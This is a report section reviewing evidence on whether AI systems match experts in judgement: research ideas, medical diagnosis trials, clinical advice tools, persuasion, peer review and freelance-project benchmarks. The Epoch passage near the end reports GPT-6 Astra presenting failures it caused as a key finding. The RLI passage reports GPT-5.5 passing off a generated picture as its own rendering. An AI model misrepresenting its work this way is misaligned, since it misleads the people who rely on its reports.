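The evidence so far suggests that AI systems are good at carrying out a brief and poor at deciding what is worth doing. GPT-5's trouble with GDPval's shortened requests is consistent with this. But part of the contrast comes from how researchers scored the work. GDPval's graders could prefer the AI system's work to the professional's. In TASTE, the answer key was a researcher's opinion, so a model with better taste than the researchers would have lost marks when it rightly disagreed with them. That can't explain scores near 50%, though, because a better judge should still agree with competent researchers more often than not, particularly on the pairs the researchers felt surest about.

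*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers more direct evidence against the pattern. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 in four areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In SnyderBench, by contrast, the models had trouble with the question and did well on the design.

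This standard penalises good ideas that nobody pursued, but experts also compared AI proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success. Those that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably not brilliant ideas that people had missed. The papers had an advantage, because researchers seldom publish an approach that failed completely, whereas nobody had tried the models' proposals.

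The two studies also have different standards for a good topic. A model can tell where a field is heading from its recent publications, but choosing a question that still matters 20 years later, as some of Snyder's did, takes more than following that trend. A convincing design for a political study also has to meet well-known rules about cause and effect, whereas a new machine-learning method has to work when someone runs it.

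Models can sometimes choose well. In the Kickstarter tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the more successful of two ventures more often than any of the investors did. Nobody had to define a good venture for it, but many earlier campaigns had shown what customers buy. In SnyderBench, TASTE and *IdeaTaste*, the models had no record of which questions or approaches had worked, and they could not run an experiment to find out. A lack of feedback therefore explains their weak results at least as well as a general inability to choose. If lack of feedback is the cause, a company's AI system should be better at choosing between routine investments, which have many precedents, than at deciding whether to enter a market that doesn't exist yet.

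## Past medical cases given to doctors and AI

Many past medical cases have a known answer, which the tests of research questions lacked, because someone eventually found out what was wrong with the patient. Researchers can remove the ending from such a case, give the rest to doctors and an AI system, and check their answers against the later diagnosis. Treatment decisions seldom have a reference like this, so researchers usually use the decision of a panel of specialists instead.

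Testing doctors and AI on past cases is inexpensive, puts no patient at risk, can give both sides the same information and leaves less room for graders' taste. The drawback is that somebody has already worked on the case and decided what to write down, so the details included can hint at the answer. For example, if a published report mentions that the patient keeps pigeons, that detail was probably relevant to the diagnosis.

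### From teaching cases to an emergency room

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues ran one of the broadest studies of this kind. (They are not the Brodeur and colleagues who had teams check published social science.) *Science* published it in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The 2024 preprint had a bolder title, with "Superhuman" before "performance". The study used OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview for the written cases and o1 for the emergency-room patients.

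The largest set was 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult cases for teaching. o1-preview wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*, an article on the published version, reports 97.9% when very close answers also count. The reported accuracy therefore depends heavily on how strict the marking is. Earlier research had recorded doctors' answers for 101 of the cases, and the model did better than the doctors on both its first choice and its top ten.

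The model might have read some of these cases in training. Brodeur and colleagues found that its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Three further experiments compared the model with doctors on smaller sets of written cases.

| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors without AI |
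|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis (perfect scores) | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | – | Senior doctors 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 |
| Planning treatment and next steps, five cases (median score) | 89% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
| Diagnosing six cases that have never been public (median score) | 97% | 92% | 76% | 74% |

The treatment cases come closest to open-ended judgement. They include questions such as which antibiotics to give and how to plan care at the end of life, and 25 expert physicians helped develop the cases and the scoring. The doctors in the last column could use conventional resources such as search engines and medical reference sites, but they worked alone. With six cases, the model's lead over doctors without AI in the last row was not statistically significant (95% interval from just below zero to 41 points).

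The doctors' scores in all three rows come from earlier experiments. For the new study, physicians graded only the model's answers, so they could not compare them blind with the doctors' answers. This could not easily explain a gap as large as the 55 points on the treatment cases, but it could matter for smaller differences.

In another experiment, o1-preview was given five problems that involved estimating probabilities, such as the chance that a patient has coronary artery disease after a positive stress test. Earlier researchers had given the same problems to 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and was clearly closer to the scientific reference only on the stress test problem.

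### Second opinions on 76 patients

The emergency-room experiment is the strongest part of the study because Brodeur and colleagues selected its cases at random rather than for being instructive. They gave the unedited records of 76 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to o1, GPT-4o and two senior doctors in three stages. The first stage contained what was known at triage, typically vital signs and a few sentences from a nurse. The second added the emergency doctor's examination and first laboratory results, and the third contained what was known when the patient was admitted to a ward or intensive care. Two other senior doctors scored every list of diagnoses without knowing its source.

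At triage, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67% of patients, and the two doctors did so for 55% and 50%, according to Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial*. At admission, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the doctors, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The preprint, which used 79 patients, gives middle-stage figures of 70% for o1 and 61% and 51% for the doctors. In one case, the doctors thought blood thinners weren't working for a patient with a clot in the lungs. The model noticed the patient's history of lupus and correctly suggested that it might be inflaming the lungs.

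Among the 76 patients, o1 was right about nine more than the better doctor at triage and two more at admission. This is good evidence that the model was at least as accurate as these two doctors, but weaker evidence of how large its advantage is over senior doctors in general.

The blinding seems to have mostly worked. In the preprint, one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.5% of the lists and correctly identified the source of 14.8%. The other correctly identified the source of only 2.7%. If the first grader's figures are both shares of all the lists, that grader was right about nine times in ten when they guessed, so they probably recognised some of the lists, though they can't have recognised many.

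Nobody tested the two doctors as a pair. If their misses at triage were independent, a merged list would have contained the right diagnosis for 78% of patients (1 − 0.45 × 0.50), well above the model's 67%. Their misses were probably not independent, since both doctors read the same few sentences. A merged list would also be longer than either doctor's own. But the experiment can't rule out that two doctors with a few minutes to talk would have matched o1.

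### A panel of doctors played by one model

In most of these experiments, somebody else had already decided what to ask and which tests to run. Microsoft's test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), leaves those decisions to the doctor or AI system. It is built from 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. Each case starts with two or three sentences, for example about a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils have not improved with antibiotics. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

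A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. If the player orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result. An earlier version replied "not available", but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

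Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), uses one language model to play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diseases. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and the fourth objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would be enough. The fifth checks for invalid test names and inconsistencies. The five then agree on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

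In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, OpenAI's o3 model suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The simulated panel considered from the start what a patient might have swallowed in hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test and spent $795.

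An AI judge compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians checked the judge on 56 diagnoses from MAI-DxO and 56 from doctors and disagreed with it on five, mostly because it had been too strict. For costs, each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, however many questions it includes, and tests are priced from an American health system's published list.

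| Who diagnosed (2025 version) | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Simulated panel on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Simulated panel on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several such panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself. Adding one panel without a budget raised accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but cut costs by about 40%. Only combining several panels made o3 significantly more accurate. Weaker models gained more from the panel. Similarly, in the creativity experiment, discussion rules helped GPT-4.1 a lot and o3 very little.

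### What the doctors were allowed to use

The 2025 comparison led to the claim that Microsoft's system was four times as accurate as doctors. The doctors were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Each worked alone, at about 12 minutes a case, and could not use search engines, language models or any other outside source. Nori and colleagues banned outside sources because the cases and their answers are online. But in *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that textbooks and colleagues are basic resources of modern medicine, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions.

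In the version that *Science* published on 22 October 2026, Microsoft's diagnostic system runs on GPT-5 and was right on 83.2% of the journal cases. A cheaper setting scored 81%. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. The system was therefore right nearly four times as often as doctors without references, but 2.3 times as often as doctors with them. News coverage such as *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate than doctors* (2026) led with the larger ratio.

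A gap of 47 points is still very large. The Chinese article *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (凤凰网, 2026) describes one case from the paper, a patient with weak legs, repeated falls, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on the nerves and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. The simulated panel connected the bleeding gums with an old stomach bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, tested vitamin C levels and found scurvy.

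The doctors still had no colleagues to consult. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues point out that expecting one generalist to solve the whole range of these cases is unrealistic, and they ask whether the system should be compared with an individual doctor or with a hospital's team of generalists and specialists. The October results support the claim that the system is better than one generalist with books and a search engine, but they don't answer that question either.

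A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. If each doctor has a 36% chance of naming the right disease, their misses are independent, and they always recognise the right answer once someone proposes it, four doctors would reach 83% (1 − 0.64⁴), the same as the system. Four generalists would do worse than this in practice, because a disease that one has never seen is often new to the others too. A team that included the right specialist could do much better. The study did not measure either kind of team.

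### Emergency cases, and a baseline that moves

Another weakness of teaching cases is that every patient has something unusual. The 2026 version therefore added 325 emergency patients who had been admitted to hospital. MAI-DxO was right on 80.3% of these and doctors on 46.8%. This shows that the system can handle more ordinary illness, but it provides little evidence about false alarms, because the set excludes people the emergency department sent home with nothing serious.

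Another AI system, MIRA, had a smaller lead over doctors on cases from a related collection of records. In a *Nature* study of June 2026, MIRA questioned simulated patients, ordered tests and wrote prescriptions in a copy of a hospital's record system. 虎嗅网's Chinese article *自主医疗AI智能体MIRA实现端到端诊疗闭环，诊断准确率优于人类医师* (2026) reports that MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for licensed specialists and 71.1% for less experienced doctors on rotation. The specialists matched MIRA on pancreatic cancer. MIRA's treatment plans followed clinical guidelines more closely than the doctors' did, but its antibiotic prescriptions sometimes departed from them.

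The two AI systems scored within eight points of each other, while the doctors' scores ranged from 47% to 78%. The studies used different patients, different doctors and different rules for what counts as correct, so the scores are not good evidence that one group of doctors was much worse. The size of an AI lead evidently depends as much on how researchers set up the doctors' side of the comparison as on the AI system. The three sets of emergency patients also come from the same Boston hospital, so they are less independent than three studies usually are, and nobody yet knows how well the results apply to a hospital that writes its notes differently.

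### Tumour boards as the answer key

Hospitals already use teams called tumour boards for cancer treatment, in which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists discuss a patient and agree on a plan. A contest between an AI system and a board would be close to the comparison this field needs, but researchers have often measured only whether the AI agrees with the board.

The best-known example predates modern language models. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) compared the recommendations of IBM's Watson system with those of a board in Bengaluru for 638 breast cancers the board had discussed between 2014 and 2016. It reported agreement in 93% of cases. Watson sorted treatments into categories, and the study counted agreement whenever Watson recommended the board's choice or only listed it for consideration. A system that lists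 more options will agree more often by this measure, even if it cannot identify the best one.

The board had also reconsidered every case on which it and Watson disagreed, without seeing Watson's answer, because treatments and guidelines had changed since the first meeting. This was sensible, but the board did not reopen the cases on which they already agreed, and reconsidering only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The second review also shows that a board's decision is an awkward standard for judging answers, since the same board may decide differently two years later.

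In *Large language model (ChatGPT) as a support tool for breast tumor board*, Sorin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the details of ten consecutive patients. Its recommendation resembled the board's for seven of them (70%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 89%). Two senior radiologists graded the model's recommendations, giving them an average of 4.3 and 4.0 out of 5. This improves on measuring agreement alone, because a grader can approve of a plan that the board did not choose. But the radiologists did not grade the board's recommendations, so the study could not show that the model's were better.

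When a board's decisions are the answer key, agreement rates can't show that an AI system is better than the board. The model also gets a written summary that usually includes the radiologist's and pathologist's findings, so the team has already done part of the work. A high agreement rate means that the model can usually predict the board's decision from that summary.

### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

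Researchers have better evidence about pooled panels, because they can combine diagnoses that doctors have already made separately. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians* (Barnett et al., 2019) used 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students list possible diagnoses for written cases. Individuals had the right answer among their top three 62.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% when the lists of nine people were combined. Pools of non-specialists also beat single specialists on cases from the specialists' own field.

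A gain of 23 points is larger than o1's leads over the two emergency doctors at triage (12 and 17 points) and MIRA's lead over specialists (10 points). The cases and scoring differ, so we can't subtract these figures from each other. Still, leads of that size over single doctors are no reason to expect a lead over a group of nine.

Pooling diagnoses can help even when each doctor is usually wrong. Condorcet's result about majorities requires each voter to be right more than half the time because it assumes two options, but a diagnosis has hundreds, and wrong answers tend to differ from each other. Suppose five doctors each have an independent 36% chance of being right and never make the same mistake. The right disease gets the most votes whenever two or more doctors name it, which happens 59% of the time. If only one names it, all five answers differ, and a random choice among them is right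 one time in five. The group is therefore right 65% of the time, nearly double the accuracy of each doctor. Real doctors do share mistakes, particularly on cases built around a misleading symptom, so 65% is close to a best case.

### Why a mixed pool can beat both sides

Zöller and colleagues (2025) added language models to such pools in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses from doctors with those of five models on 2,133 written cases. The pool of five models was more accurate than most individual doctors, but pools that mixed doctors and models did better than single doctors, single models, pools of doctors and pools of models. Mixed pools did better because doctors and models tend to make different errors, and doctors often knew the diagnosis when the models missed it.

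An invented example shows how a weaker judge can improve a pool. Three models diagnose 100 patients. They all give the right answer for 70. For the other 30, they give three different answers, one of which is right for 20 patients. Choosing at random among the three gets about 7 of the 30 right, for a total of 77%. Then a doctor joins who is right on 12 of those 30 patients and whose mistakes never match a model's. For eight patients, the doctor agrees with the one model that is right, and that answer wins. For the other 22, all four answers differ, and a random choice adds about four more correct diagnoses. The pool is now right on 82% of patients, even if the doctor alone is right on little more than half.

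In the Kickstarter tournament, by contrast, averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's produced a worse ranking than Gemini's alone, partly because the two overlapped heavily. The average also always gave the investor's mistakes half the weight, whereas in a vote between diagnoses, a mistake that only one voter makes is usually outvoted.

The models in the mixed pools are now old, and the benefit of adding doctors should shrink as models improve. If a system is right on 83% of cases, doctors can help only with the remaining 17%, and only if they are often right on those. That seems doubtful for a set of cases on which one generalist is right 36% of the time, though a group of specialists might still help.

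It also matters whether a doctor or a fixed rule combines the human and AI answers. In the earlier experiments that Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison, doctors using GPT-4 scored 76% on the six unreleased cases, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors could ignore the model's answer, and presumably some did when it was right, whereas a fixed rule gives that answer the same weight every time.

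### What a written case leaves out

Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). Microsoft's game tests some of the skills a doctor needs without a summary, because the player has to think of the right question. But the Gatekeeper always answers truthfully and in clinical language. The patient who drank hand sanitiser admitted it when the simulated panel asked. A real patient might have denied it or been too confused to answer, and a doctor would have had to notice that something was wrong with the story.

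Turning a confused story into a clear medical problem is a separate skill. Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, thinks AI systems will eventually master it. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he disagrees with more optimistic colleagues about what would follow, because doctors do much for patients besides choosing a diagnosis and a treatment, and patients may still want that from them.

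Written cases also leave out what doctors learn by seeing and examining a patient. The emergency-room model could not see how distressed or ill a patient looked, and EMJ's *Advanced AI Language Model Outperforms Physicians in Reasoning Tasks* lists reading scans and bedside assessment among the tasks that are still hard for current systems. The missing information can favour either side. Doctors reading a file cannot examine the patient themselves, so the test may understate their ability. But the model is given the findings of a nurse or doctor who did examine the patient, and it would have had nothing to work from without those notes.

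Real care also continues after the first answer. In Microsoft's game, the player commits to a single final diagnosis. A doctor who is unsure can start a treatment that is safe under either of two diagnoses, ask the patient to come back in a few days, and change the plan if the fever has not gone. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment immediately and who can go home. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that tests should therefore cover the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final answer. Microsoft's cost score partly does this, but it treats a painful biopsy and a blood test as equal if they have the same price.

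Finally, nobody in a replayed case has to answer for the result. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the emergency-room study, says there is no formal framework yet for deciding who is accountable when an AI system makes a mistake. Accountability also changes what doctors do. A doctor who might have to explain a missed blood clot to the patient's family has a reason to order an extra scan, but Microsoft's game counts that scan only as a cost.

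## What happens when AI judgement is used in real work

When a hospital or company acts on an AI system's judgement, a good answer leads to a better result only if several other things go right. The real cases have to resemble the test cases, and the system has to get information as good as it had in the test. The person it advises has to follow the advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Someone then has to carry out the decision, and the decision has to affect the outcome.

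Much of an AI system's advantage in a test can disappear before it affects outcomes. Suppose a system improves the treatment plan for 200 of every 1,000 patients in a test. In a real clinic, the notes contain what the system needs for only 100 of those 200. The clinician follows the advice for 50 of them, and 40 of those patients take the treatment as prescribed. If the better treatment changes the course of the illness for one in ten, four patients in 1,000 benefit. Blind comparisons and replayed medical cases measure only the quality of the answer, so they would show the 200 improved plans but not how many patients benefit.

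### Nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya

One randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect of AI advice on patients' health at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool checked the notes that officers typed during a visit and displayed advice with a green, yellow or red signal, and officers could ignore the advice.

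The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know which officers had used the tool decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the result because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it. The best estimate is that the tool leads to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the plausible range is from 13 fewer to one more.

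In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan than officers without it. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they used antibiotics correctly.

The trial makes a large benefit to patients unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer (14 patients with the tool, 17 without), and simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them. An average can also hide important individual cases. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer named Njeri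 credits the tool with helping her catch a child's serious condition, which a specialist later confirmed.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of nearly the same tool in the same network, covered more visits (39,849) but did not randomize them individually. According to Agweyu and colleagues' summary, the tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. However, the study found no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes.

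Both studies compared individual clinicians with and without the tool, so they can't show how GPT-4o would do alone or against a team. Officers in Kenya often have no senior colleague to consult, so the tool partly provided the help a team would have given.

### The same plans, judged by people who had met the patient

A study in Nigeria helps explain how plans can look better without improving care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked 21 community health workers at two clinics to see patients and write a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The health workers' plans never affected treatment, so the study tests whether advice improves decisions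 but not whether it improves patients' outcomes.

The study covered 660 patients. After reading the model's comments, health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and test orders for 33%. They overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. Three academic physicians who read the notes afterwards also rated the assisted plans more highly than the unassisted ones. Their ratings come from only 491 of the patients, because a software error had put the unassisted plan first for all the earlier patients.

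The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

The academic physicians' more favourable opinion still deserves some weight, because they had more postgraduate training than the physicians at the clinics. A plan could also lose marks for differing from the treating physician's even if it was better. But the laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion, and they don't clearly support the academics' view.

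Someone who reads a note can judge whether the plan fits it, but can't see what the health worker forgot to ask. Any blind comparison of finished documents has this weakness if the graders know only what is in the documents. Missing information was only part of the problem in Nigeria, though. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

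### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

People who use an AI system are supposed to filter out its mistakes, but the Nigerian health workers hardly did. They received an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient and followed about a third, but they were only slightly more likely than chance to pick those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, so following a random third of them would not, on average, bring plans any closer.

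In the Kenyan trial, the bigger problem was that officers did not fully follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which warn of critical concerns, and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe in 92% of cases and as unsafe to some degree in 4%. Officers followed it completely in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their choice justified only 28% of the time.

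Clinicians using the tool in 2024 also made the opposite mistake of accepting harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 records from the Kenyan clinics. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, clinicians fully removed a risk present in their first version. The tool may still have done more good than harm, but the balance is much closer than one would expect from the review's finding that 99% of its guidance on managing patients agreed with local guidelines.

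People may get better at filtering AI advice if they find out when it was wrong. A review of 74 studies found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. A reanalysis of those studies, described in idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), found that people with AI tended to beat the better of the two when they received both explanations from the AI and feedback on the right answer. They did distinctly worse with explanations but no feedback. Only ten of the studies gave any feedback, and none compared people with and without it in the same experiment, so something else about those ten could explain the difference. It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models.

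Clinics provide little feedback of this kind, because a patient who doesn't come back may have recovered or gone elsewhere. Fatigue can also reduce doctors' use of AI. In an emergency-department trial summarised by Yesil (2026) in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, doctors used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts wore on, even though a second opinion may be most useful late in a shift.

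Good advice from AI can also be expensive to follow. In a study of 200 cases reported in Xi (2026), *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. The models' plans were not necessarily worse, since more tests can catch more disease, but the hospital or patient has to pay for the thoroughness that a grader rewards. In the Kenyan trial, by contrast, antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents per patient, and running the model cost four cents.

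### Persuasion with real money

Persuasion is the clearest case of an AI advantage in tests carrying over to a real choice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again.

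The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than that. After 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than it did.

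The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. After the conversation, each person could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The 18 professional canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new donation. On policy questions, after a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

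The stakes were also low. Nobody in the experiment could give more than a pound, while the canvassers' company had raised an average of about £36.50 from each of its 22,583 donors. Everyone communicated in writing with strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text. A doctor who has known a patient for years, or a canvasser on a doorstep, might do better against the AI than these results suggest.

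Persuasion is a narrower skill than judgement because the persuader starts with the conclusion. A canvasser does not have to decide whether giving to Save the Children is the best use of the money. The canvasser also learns within minutes whether the attempt worked, whereas a company may wait years to learn whether it entered the right market.

A persuader can succeed without being right. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted them to messages as short and slow as the debaters', they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners mostly could not tell them apart. A persuasive AI adviser could therefore get more of its advice accepted, whether good or bad.

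*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Claude's lead over the canvassers makes the prediction about persuasion seem less likely to hold. It doesn't refute the prediction, because the canvassers worked alone and giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against the donor's interests.

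### AI reviews of 22,977 papers

AI peer review has moved from tests to large-scale use. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the artificial-intelligence conference AAAI-26 gave every paper that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system wrote all 22,977 AI reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar each. The people who decided which papers should advance could read these reviews, but they contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

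The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each about one review. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was 0.67 points, on a scale from −2 to 2, for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% said the AI review had found a concern that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught.

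These ratings are weaker evidence than the blind comparisons of reviews, because people knew which reviews came from AI and chose whether to respond. The mix of respondents also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors had a reason to be harder on the human reviewers, who could score their papers badly, and they preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

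In the survey, 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 56% said it had not. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews led the conference to accept better papers. A future conference could test this by withholding AI reviews from a random half of its committees and comparing the papers the two halves accept.

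### Whole freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI systems can complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The 240 projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Evaluators compare the AI system's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least equally good.

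When the test launched in 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5's score is about 12% to 21%.

In GDPval, OpenAI's test of work samples, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals. The gap between this result and the one on freelance projects is probably due mainly to the type of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, whereas the freelance projects include architecture, animation, 3D models and audio. Agents are still poor at using the specialised software for these, and they can fail to notice that they are. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead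 of a rendering of its own crude 3D model.

A client also needs every part of a project to be usable. If a project has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. Among the early agents' failures, 36% involved incomplete work and 18% involved technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. In GDPval, a report with one weak section can still beat a professional's.

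Project length doesn't seem to explain the agents' low scores. Their success rates did not fall as projects got longer, since current models can do some work in minutes that takes people hours, such as coding. They still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The low overall score is therefore weak evidence about open-ended judgement. The early agents' few successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are two of the kinds of work closest to professional advice. The index also excludes projects that require client contact or take a long time to evaluate, which are among the harder parts of an adviser's job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of such tests, argues that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession.

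The research organisation Epoch AI has tested AI systems on its own jobs, including planning research, which calls for more judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria the organisation would apply to an employee's work. They count this as failure because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Readers of the finished report could easily miss such a mistake unless they checked how the experiment was run.

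In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models and found that all of them still fell short of the standard for employees. The tasks came from one small organisation and were marked by its own criteria. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task from the October set once Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks lean towards what models can't yet do.

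### Company profits and trading profits

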